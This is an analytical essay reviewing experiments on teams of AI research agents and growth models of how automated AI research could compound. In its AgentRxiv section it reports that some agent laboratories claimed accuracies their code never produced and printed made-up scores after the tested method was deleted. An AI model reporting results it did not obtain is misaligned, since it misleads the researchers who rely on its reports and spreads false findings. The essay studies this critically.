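In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) set up automated laboratories that publish papers for one another. Each laboratory is a group of agents that reads earlier work, plans an experiment, runs the code and writes up the result. The laboratories looked for prompting methods that raise the accuracy of a small model, GPT-4o mini, on the 500 maths problems of MATH-500. The model scored 70.2% with an ordinary prompt.

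| Arrangement | Papers written | Best accuracy | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory that cannot read its earlier papers | 40 | 73.8% | 5.1% |
| One laboratory that builds on its earlier papers | 40 | 78.2% | 11.4% |
| Three laboratories that read one another's papers | 120 | 79.8% | 13.7% |

A laboratory that could not read its own earlier papers was in effect making 40 independent attempts, and it made little progress after about the tenth. Giving a single laboratory access to its earlier papers added 4.4 points.

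Sharing between laboratories adds a further gain that is smaller and much less certain, at 1.6 points, or eight problems out of 500. The three laboratories tried three times as many methods on the same problems as one laboratory, which gave them more chances to score well by luck. They also cost $280, compared with $92 for one. A fair baseline would be the best of three isolated laboratories that each build on their own papers, at about the same total cost. Schmidgall and Moor ran three more isolated laboratories, but they report only the average, 77.4%. One of the three could have matched the 79.8% reached with sharing if the other two averaged 76.2%. The averages are easier to compare, at 78.7% for the sharing laboratories and 77.6% for all four isolated ones. Because there was only one trial of sharing, a gap of about a point is weak evidence that sharing helps.

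Sharing saved time. The three laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. The seven papers are probably per laboratory, in which case the three wrote about 21 in total and would have finished sooner but done nearly as much work.

Shared papers can also spread false results. Some laboratories reported accuracies that their code never produced, and some programs printed made-up scores after an automatic repair step had deleted the method under test. Schmidgall and Moor protected the published figures by checking the code by hand before reporting any accuracy, but other laboratories could read a paper as soon as it was uploaded.

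### A shared record with and without discussion

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) removes parts of a team's communication one at a time to test which ones matter. The team has nine Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents. Three analysts propose experiments and the other six agents run them. All nine can read a shared record of the best program so far, every result and a list of dead ends. They criticise one another's proposals before anyone runs them, and when progress stalls they discuss what to try next and regroup around new directions.

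The team's main task was to improve the training code of a small language model. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes on one processor and then measures bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode a byte of text it has not trained on. Lower is better, and the original code scored 0.998.

| Arrangement | Best score |
|---|---|
| Full team | 0.9777 |
| Shared record, no discussion | 0.9814 |
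| Shared record and discussion, no analysts | 0.9817 |
| Shared record and discussion, groups fixed in advance | 0.9833 |
| Six isolated agents | 0.9833 |

Five of the six isolated agents found the same first improvement within their first two experiments: halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Gao and colleagues estimate that about a third of the budget went on duplicate experiments. The agents then took different paths and ended with incompatible programs, so nobody could combine their gains.

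A shared record let agents build on one another's improvements and avoid approaches already known to fail. But without discussion, different groups still tested the same ranges of settings, and the team needed about 1.85 times as many experiments as a comparable full team to reach a similar score. At face value, the record improved the result by 0.0019 and discussion improved it by another 0.0037, about twice as much.

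That split is uncertain because each reduced version ran only once. Three runs of the full team scored 0.9777, 0.9780 and 0.9795, a spread of 0.0018, which is almost as large as the benefit of the record. The benefit of discussion is less likely to be due to chance, since it is still 0.0030 when calculated from the average of the three full runs instead of the best one. But turning off discussion also prevented the agents from regrouping. When Gao and colleagues fixed the groups in advance, a team that kept both the record and the discussion did no better than isolated agents. When they instead fixed the groups that the full team had chosen for itself, the score was 0.9794, about the same as the weakest full run.

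Results on three biomedical tasks are no tidier. Higher is better on all of them.

| Task | Isolated agents | Shared record, no discussion | Full team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a drug blocks a heart channel | 0.853 | 0.819 | 0.867 |
| Predicting how cells communicate | 0.435 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins | 0.784 | 0.714 | 0.873 |

Isolated agents beat agents that shared a record but didn't otherwise communicate on two of the three tasks, so a record alone doesn't reliably help. On the heart task, three runs of the full team averaged 0.853, the same as the isolated agents' score. Only the cell task shows a large benefit from the record, and that result also comes from single runs.

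### One agent with the whole budget

The six isolated agents in the language-model test split 50 experiments, about eight each, so none could build a long chain of improvements. This handicap has little to do with their lack of communication. Gao and colleagues also ran Autoresearch, a program by Andrej Karpathy in which one agent repeatedly changes the training code and keeps the changes that lower the score. With all 50 experiments to itself, this agent reached 0.9790, which is much better than the six isolated agents, better than the team with a silent record, and within the range of the full team's three runs. After 83 experiments it reached 0.9773.

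Much of the apparent disadvantage of isolation therefore came from splitting one long search into six short ones. The relay model with exponential step times likewise predicts that sharing saves time but not total effort. Team size mattered little up to nine agents. One analyst and one experimenter reached 0.9777, the same as the full team of nine, while a team of 14 reached only 0.9821.

A team may still help once a single agent runs out of ideas. Starting from the 0.9777 program, with the same list of dead ends, the full team accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730. The single agent accepted none in 100 experiments and never proposed the change that gave the team its first gain. But each side ran only once, and one of the team's seven accepted improvements was just a new measurement of the starting program.

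The best-replicated comparison used a different task, predicting how mutations affect the binding of the coronavirus spike protein. The team and the single agent each had three runs, with the same number of experiments per run. The team's correlations with laboratory measurements ranged from 0.834 to 0.841, and the single agent's from 0.805 to 0.816. The worst team run therefore beat the best of three single-agent runs, which together used three times as many experiments. If the two methods were equally good, the team would take the top three places by chance one time in 20. Gao and colleagues did not equalize token use, and the team used more tokens. That matters less when running experiments costs much more than deciding which to run.

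### Equal numbers of agents

*CORAL* made a comparison closer to best-of-n. Its four agents shared notes, reusable procedures and every scored attempt. They beat the best of four independent runs on all three optimization tasks tested. On one of these tasks, writing fast code for a simulated processor, a single agent's code took 1,350 cycles and the team's took 1,103. Results are averages over four trials.

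The team did more work than the single agent, because runs on this task continued until they stopped improving. The single agent made 56 scored attempts and the team made 596. Four independent agents that each stopped at 56 would have made about 224 in total. Some of the team's gain may come from teammates giving one another reasons to continue. That is a benefit of communicating, but an instruction to keep going might also provide it.

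Memory again helped about as much as teammates. A single agent that could not write notes or save procedures needed 1,601 cycles, 251 more than one that could. Adding three communicating teammates saved another 247 cycles. In the team's runs, attempts that started from another agent's code set a new best 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts. Agents had good reason to borrow from whoever was ahead, so this difference does not show that mixing ideas caused the success.

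*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) compared a pair of agents that shared results and records of failures against a pair that did not, with three runs of each. The agents worked on GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method for language models. Sharing made progress faster and raised the average best score. Both conditions used the same number of agents, which makes this a cleaner test than most, but three runs can reveal only a large effect.

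Sharing experience does not always help, even when the score is exact. In *AReaL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave four agents an hour each to speed up code for graphics processors. They tested two models on four tasks. The weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, failed one task under every arrangement, which left seven comparisons. Sharing made the final code faster in five of them. In the other two, both with Luna, it made the code 31% and 13% slower.

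When Zhou and colleagues also gave the agents different research roles, the code was 2% to 28% faster than the independent agents' code in all seven comparisons. The roles may have kept the agents from all pursuing one idea, as Park and colleagues' rule about distinct approaches is meant to do. The experiment had no group with roles and no sharing, so the roles might have produced the whole gain without sharing. Each figure comes from one run, and the arrangements did not have matched computing budgets.

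### Talking before the experiment or comparing results after it

Teams can also differ in when their agents communicate. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements on a version of the same language-model training task, with time limits of 300 and 600 seconds. In one, several subagents each changed the code and tested it separately. A coordinator then tried to merge the successful changes, and the next round started from the best result. In the other, agents specializing in architecture, optimization and efficiency took turns editing one program and passed on their reasoning before the program was tested.

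With the 300-second limit, the subagents found seven improvements in 50 rounds and the expert team found three. The subagents' changes were repetitive, and many shrank the same part of the network. The experts changed several things at once, such as the attention pattern and the learning-rate schedule, but their programs crashed more often because one expert's edit could break another's.

Counting improvements per round favours the subagents, since they tested several programs in each round and the experts tested only one. Shen and colleagues report no repeated runs, so seven against three could easily be luck. The subagents were also not fully independent, because they read a common file of past successes and failures and started every round from the current best program. This setup is closer to the fork-and-flush method of Cai and colleagues than to best-of-n, so its better result is evidence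 for parallel testing with a shared record rather than for isolation.

### How work accumulates in longer runs

Two longer runs show how findings spread through a team, but not what isolated agents would have achieved. In *Agora*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had 13 agents work for nearly 12 days on setting the parameters of a new language model without training it, using only 141 existing models. The agents chose their own experiments and published every result, hypothesis and failure in a shared history.

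The agents published 1,703 contributions and lowered the score from 3.39 to 1.899 bits per byte. The history of the best solution includes work by all 13 agents, and 115 of the 144 links in that history join contributions from different accounts. But the first 18 scored contributions, all made within about 13 hours of the first attempt, provided 98% of the improvement. The other 1,106 lowered the score by another 0.03. The last recorded improvement was 0.0000003, far less than the difference in score when the same code runs on two types of processor.

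Reading the same record also drew the agents towards the same ideas. After five days, more than a third of their activity belonged to one cluster of similar work. Zhang and colleagues then added views that showed neglected directions, and told eight agents to prefer those directions when one cluster dominated. Within three hours of the new prompt, an agent exploring a neglected part of the network set a new best score. The intervention may have helped, but the run had no control group. Zhang and colleagues say measuring the effect on efficiency would require a matched comparison.

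Machine-learning agents can combine their work in a way most other teams can't, by averaging the parameters of two trained models, which sometimes gives a model better than either. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents working on post-training, the later stage of training that improves a language model's abilities. For almost 16 hours, the agents read one another's files but wrote no notes for teammates and used none of their models. Sharing then spread quickly, and from hour 21, every model that set a new best score was either an average of several agents' models or trained from such an average.

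The isolated agents in *AutoScientists* could not make this kind of combination. It doesn't always require communication during the work, because a user could average the models of independent agents at the end. But agents do have to exchange models partway through if they are to continue training from the average.

### When the value of research shows late

Nearly all these tasks return a score within minutes or hours, and the agents optimize that score. Some of the gains they find may depend on the test being short. Halving the batch size gives a model more updates in five minutes, but the same change might be useless or harmful in a training run that lasts weeks. Selecting hundreds of changes by their scores on one small set of text also favours changes that happen to suit that text.

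Other discoveries do carry over. Gao and colleagues applied the method their agents had developed on the spike protein, unchanged, to 217 sets of protein measurements, and the average correlation rose from 0.657 to 0.700. The best prompting method from Schmidgall and Moor's single laboratory also helped on three other benchmarks with the same model. Across five models, the average gain was smaller, and accuracy on graduate science questions fell slightly. Neither study tested whether findings from communicating agents carry over better than findings from isolated ones.

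Delayed results would also change what agents can usefully share. Zhou and colleagues point out that a valuable idea can score poorly at first because its implementation is faulty, while an early gain may hold only under narrow conditions. If a training method's benefit appears only in a large model, agents can't confirm one another's progress at each step, and Park and colleagues consider that confirmation essential. A team that follows early scores could abandon the right idea together, while separate agents or teams would be more likely to include one that keeps pursuing it.

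Longer experiments would make some kinds of communication more valuable, however. Duplicating a week-long run on thousands of processors wastes far more computation than duplicating a five-minute run, and discussing a proposal or checking a record of failures first takes little effort by comparison. When scores take longer to arrive, agents therefore have more reason to share plans and negative results, and less reason to copy whichever solution currently leads.

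There is little direct evidence on tasks that withhold the score. Wang and colleagues' judge graded only the final file on two tasks. Ten teams of ten agents did better than 100 independent agents on one of them and slightly worse on the other. Even on these tasks, the wait for a score was only 12 hours.

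## What the results imply for the speed of AI research

How fast AI research could progress over several years depends more on whether a team's lead over independent runs keeps growing as agents are added than on the size of that lead on one task. If agents come to do most AI research, there could be very many of them, and a lead that stops growing at five or ten agents would have a limited effect.

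### A model of compounding progress

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much computing to train a model of given ability. The model is

dA/dt = c · A^φ · L^λ,

where L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers will see the growth rate of A fall over time, because ideas become harder to find.

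The parallelization exponent λ measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Researchers duplicate some of one another's work, so λ is normally lower. Doubling their number makes progress 1.41 times as fast if λ = 0.5 and 1.62 times as fast if λ = 0.7.

Suppose that agents do all the research and that doubling A lets the same hardware run twice as many of them. L then rises in proportion to A, so progress is proportional to A^(φ+λ) and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). The growth rate rises over time only if φ + λ is greater than 1.

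With φ = 0.4, the sum is 0.9 if λ = 0.5 and 1.1 if λ = 0.7. This small difference has large effects. The table assumes that the first doubling of A takes one year in both cases.

| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1 year | 1 year |
| Eleventh doubling | 2 years | 6 months |
| First ten doublings together | 13.9 years | 7.5 years |
| Next ten doublings together | 27.9 years | 3.7 years |

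With λ = 0.5, each doubling takes 7% longer than the one before. With λ = 0.7, each takes 7% less time, and A becomes infinite after about 15 years. That is impossible for a real technology, so the equation must stop applying before then.

The condition φ + λ > 1 is the same as r > 1, where r = λ / (1 − φ). Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ and φ separately, because during steady growth it equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives r = 1, right at the threshold. They list estimates of growth in A from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending partly on the scale of the models and on which improvements count. If inputs still tripled each year, r would be between 0.4 and 2.1. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.7 increases r by 40%, which is small compared with this uncertainty.

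### Where communication enters the model

If communication makes a group of agents twice as productive whatever its size, c doubles and all the times in the table halve. With λ = 0.5, the eleventh doubling takes one year instead of two, but each doubling still takes 7% longer than the last. Any other constant gain would also shorten all the doublings by the same factor and leave the 7% unchanged.

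If the gain from communication instead grows with the number of agents, multiplying output by L^0.2, it raises λ from 0.5 to 0.7 and turns slowing growth into accelerating growth. The advantage of communicating would have to grow by only 15% each time the number of agents doubles, but it would have to keep growing, to four times its original size after a thousandfold increase in agents and 16 times after a millionfold increase. The largest team that Wang and colleagues compared with independent runs had 100 agents.

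Dividing agents into many small teams would mostly raise c if the best team size stays fixed. With teams of ten, doubling the number of agents only doubles the number of independent attempts. The best size did increase with the budget on some of Wang and colleagues' tasks, so the gain might keep growing slowly, but they tested too small a range to show how far.

Human researchers read papers, attend conferences and copy methods that work, so an estimate of r from past progress already includes whatever they gain from sharing. Cunningham and colleagues use this history to predict the effect of AI labour. Agents might therefore need to share their work well just to match human researchers' λ, and isolated agents could fall short.

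### From teams of five to λ

On the ARC-AGI-3 games, teams of three matched 13 independent agents and teams of five matched 33. If the number of independent agents matched rises as a power of team size k, the power is

ln(33/13) / ln(5/3) ≈ 1.8.

The figure of about 1.8 is not λ, and a λ that high would be extraordinary. The figure comes from only two points, three agents and five, and any two points fit a power law perfectly. One agent matches one agent by definition, and including that point gives a power of 2.3 between one agent and three, so the power is already lower between three and five. Park and colleagues say that returns may diminish beyond five agents.

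The larger problem is that the result measures a team by how many independent agents it matches, and an additional independent agent often adds very little. If the output of n independent agents grows as n^0.1, a team of k agents that matches k^1.8 independent ones has output that grows only as k^0.18. On Wang and colleagues' attention-layer task, increasing the number of independent agents from ten to 100 raised the expected best score by only about 5%, so a team could match an enormous number of independent agents on such a task and still be only slightly better than ten of them.

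Solve rates avoid this problem but don't determine the exponent. Park and colleagues report how often agents came within a given number of levels of finishing a game. The last two columns, calculated from their figures, show the power of k that fits the change from three agents to five.

| Levels short of finishing | Team of three | Team of five | Power for teams | Power for independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
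| 5 or fewer | 52.8% | 64.1% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 or fewer | 28.2% | 33.6% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 or fewer | 16.6% | 22.9% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 or fewer | 7.2% | 16.2% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 or none | 4.8% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| None (game finished) | 4.6% | 8.0% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The power is higher for teams in five of the six rows, which is some evidence that communication improves the returns to adding agents at this size. But the same runs give powers from 0.3 to 1.6 depending on what counts as success, and a few games strongly affect the lower rows.

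The exponent also depends on whether L counts agents or the computing they use. Teams of three wrote about 8 million output tokens and teams of five about 24 million, so a team with 1.7 times as many agents wrote three times as much. Counting tokens instead of agents lowers the exponent for finished games from 1.1 to 0.5. Tokens are the better unit for the growth model, because hardware limits how much text a company's agents can process.

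A solve rate cannot exceed 100%, so it doesn't measure the rate of progress. In the idealised relay, a team's speed is proportional to its size, so λ is 1, but only because the model assumes that agents never duplicate work. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, a single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten, and Gao and colleagues' *AutoScientists* did worse with 14 agents than with nine. If adding agents to one team lowers its output, λ is negative over that range, although a company could avoid the loss by splitting the team.

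The experiments therefore support a higher c for research that resembles their tasks, but don't establish a higher λ. Trammell's proposed test with increasingly large groups would come closer to measuring λ, especially if the agents worked on improving AI software. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could give teams random amounts of labour and computing for experiments, using agents in place of people to lower the cost. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both.

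### What forecasters assume about adding agents

Forecasts that AI progress will compound rapidly do not necessarily assume that agents work well in parallel. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models when AI will fully automate coding and later reach superintelligence. The model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier AI 2027 model did, largely because it predicts smaller speed-ups of AI research before then.

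By default, the model raises the amount of coding labour to the power 0.5, so 100 times as many coding agents count as only ten times as many. It also treats coding labour and computing power for experiments as slight complements, so if computing power is fixed, even unlimited coding labour could speed up experiments only so much. What happens after coding is automated depends heavily on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them.

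Forethought, a research organisation that has studied whether software progress could become explosive on fixed hardware, frames the question in terms of r, so a low λ does not by itself rule out an explosion. If λ is only 0.3 but φ is 0.8, r is 1.5 and growth accelerates. Someone who doubts that many agents can work together can therefore still expect accelerating growth, provided that ideas do not become much harder to find.

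In Trammell's article for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, the outcome depends on how fast better methods of working in parallel raise the limit on what extra researchers can add. If the limit keeps up with the growth in agents, it makes no difference. If it rises somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate.

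Shared logs, forums and rules against duplicate work are methods of this kind, so experiments on communication are directly relevant to Trammell's argument. The experiments show that some methods help a small group do more, but not how quickly agents could invent better ones for groups of thousands or millions. Trammell also points out that automation could speed up research without more agents, because the agents could develop better taste much faster than people do.

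Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) is more optimistic about coordination. It predicts that developers will stop assigning agents fixed roles in prompts and instead train models to decide how many helpers to start, how to split a task and how to handle conflicts. If this works, results from models that were only prompted to work in a team could underestimate what later teams achieve. But the article's main example is weak evidence for a higher λ. A multi-agent version of Claude Research beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test but used 3.75 times as many tokens, and the article attributes much of the improvement in such systems to extra tokens. It also expects the largest gains on tasks that can be divided into parts, but does not say what share of tasks can be.

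### Better researchers instead of more researchers

Research taste could matter more than λ. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of research taste with eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, always wrote and ran the code. This separates taste from programming skill. Each run could use one GPU for up to 40 hours.

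The baseline for each task was the best attempt by any of 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent as the models. If an expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months, compared with every 14 months before that.

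A multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same hardware. If this holds for research in general, taste multiplies dA/dt directly, whereas doubling the number of agents multiplies it by only 1.41 when λ = 0.5. Suppose that taste grows as A^τ. Growth then accelerates if

φ + λ + τ > 1.

With φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.5, τ only has to be slightly above 0.1. Jaffe and Sherburn find that the multiplier doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that raising A by 1% adds about 0.065 points. Together, these estimates imply a τ of about 1, far above that threshold. Even the slower rate from before December 2025, one doubling per 15.7 points, implies a τ of about 0.3.

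When Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster rate into the AI Futures Project's model, the probability that better taste alone would make AI research accelerate rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It holds only if the recent trend continues and skills that *TasteVal* does not test, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve just as fast.

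Several of their other results support a slower forecast. The quality of a model's final solution, relative to the expert's, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two measures can differ because progress usually slows late in a run. A model slightly better than an expert may reach the expert's final score many hours earlier and then improve very little. The faster trend measures how quickly models reach results that people can also reach, and models may reach new results at a different rate.

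The models' ideas were also not very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 final submissions, and it found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The human submissions had none either. Tuning and combining known methods could eventually stop producing gains.

*TasteVal* also gives little information about λ, because each model ran one experiment at a time and never worked with other agents. Jaffe and Sherburn note that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. The transcripts suggest that lucky results could spread to every member of a team of agents like Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The strongest human experts measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored gains smaller than that.

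### Experiments, checking and institutions

The simple growth model assumes that progress needs only labour. AI research also needs computing for experiments, and agents cannot speed up a week-long training run by communicating. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments and other research used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, leaving 10% for final training runs. It is still unclear whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing for experiments, because the only estimate of this that they cite was inconclusive.

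Better algorithms could reduce the compute that experiments need, and agents could run fewer experiments if they could predict the results. In *TasteVal*, models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction of an experiment's score. But some algorithms only help at large scale, and a company has to acquire more hardware before it can benefit from those, however many agents it has.

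Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the feedback loop is today. In their calibration, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after models had gained about 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9% per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is too high. They also expect each point to have a larger effect in the future, so the loop could cross the threshold later.

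On these figures, a 1% rise in A increases effective research labour by about 0.56%, whereas the simple model assumes 1%. The condition for acceleration becomes φ + 0.56λ > 1. With φ = 0.4, the left side reaches only 0.96 even if research work is perfectly parallel (λ = 1). If φ is 0.4 or lower, better communication alone could not make today's progress accelerate, although it could contribute once agents do more of the research.

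Jaffe and Sherburn added research taste to the same calibration, counting it only as a multiplier on the computing used for experiments. In their model, if research is fully automated, progress keeps accelerating on its own across most of the plausible range for the value of better AI researchers relative to more of them. If a third of research spending still goes to people, this holds only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

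Agents may also improve only some parts of AI development. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and agents make one of them ten times as efficient. Total computing falls to 55% of its original level, so A rises by a factor of 1.8. Even if that process needed no computing, A would only double. Speeding up code for graphics processors, a common task in the team experiments, has a similar limit, because code that already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

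Gains of this kind are likely to come first where results are easy to check, which is also where communicating teams have done best. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' compute multipliers fell by about half. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, but models may have a much smaller advantage where researchers have to decide for themselves what counts as progress.

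Institutions could limit progress too. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. More productive agents would not remove that constraint if their discoveries still need new hardware.

### Evidence from inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. This figure measures how long the agents ran, although Kahn described it as research output. Even if an hour of agent work were as useful as an hour of human work, total labour would be 4.1 times the human labour alone. That would make research about 2.0 times as fast with λ = 0.5, or 2.7 times with λ = 0.7, before allowing for any shortage of computing.

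People still guide much of this work. Over the previous six months, researchers had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote. If every agent needs some human attention, better software does not necessarily increase L in proportion to A.

OpenAI names computing power and the tasks hardest to automate as likely bottlenecks. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's available computing power had also grown, so agents don't account for all of the increase. When new security rules restricted work on the Astra model in August, the number of processors that researchers assigned to it fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, which suggests that computing power is scarce.

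A second report in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), shows agents improving quickly but unevenly. In October they completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents succeeded at 79% of training-run monitoring tasks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve models. This difference affects compounding because the coding work will increasingly limit the pace of research that needs both.

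AI usage has grown faster than success. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Nobody outside the company can tell from these figures how much the extra agents added to research progress, or whether agents that shared findings added more than agents that worked alone.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the November data to argue that forecasts overestimate what agents can do in real research. Forecasters often measure an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, counted in human working time. At 80% success, estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the tasks agents completed inside OpenAI, and those in the original AI 2027 scenario were 111 times as long. Naam also finds that task lengths at OpenAI grew more slowly from June to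 October than either forecast predicted.

The comparison is not exact, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate and may give agents harder or vaguer work as the agents improve. That would hold down measured success even if ability rose quickly. But forecasts of compounding depend on how agents perform on the work researchers need done, and at OpenAI that work is still considerably harder for agents than benchmark results suggest.
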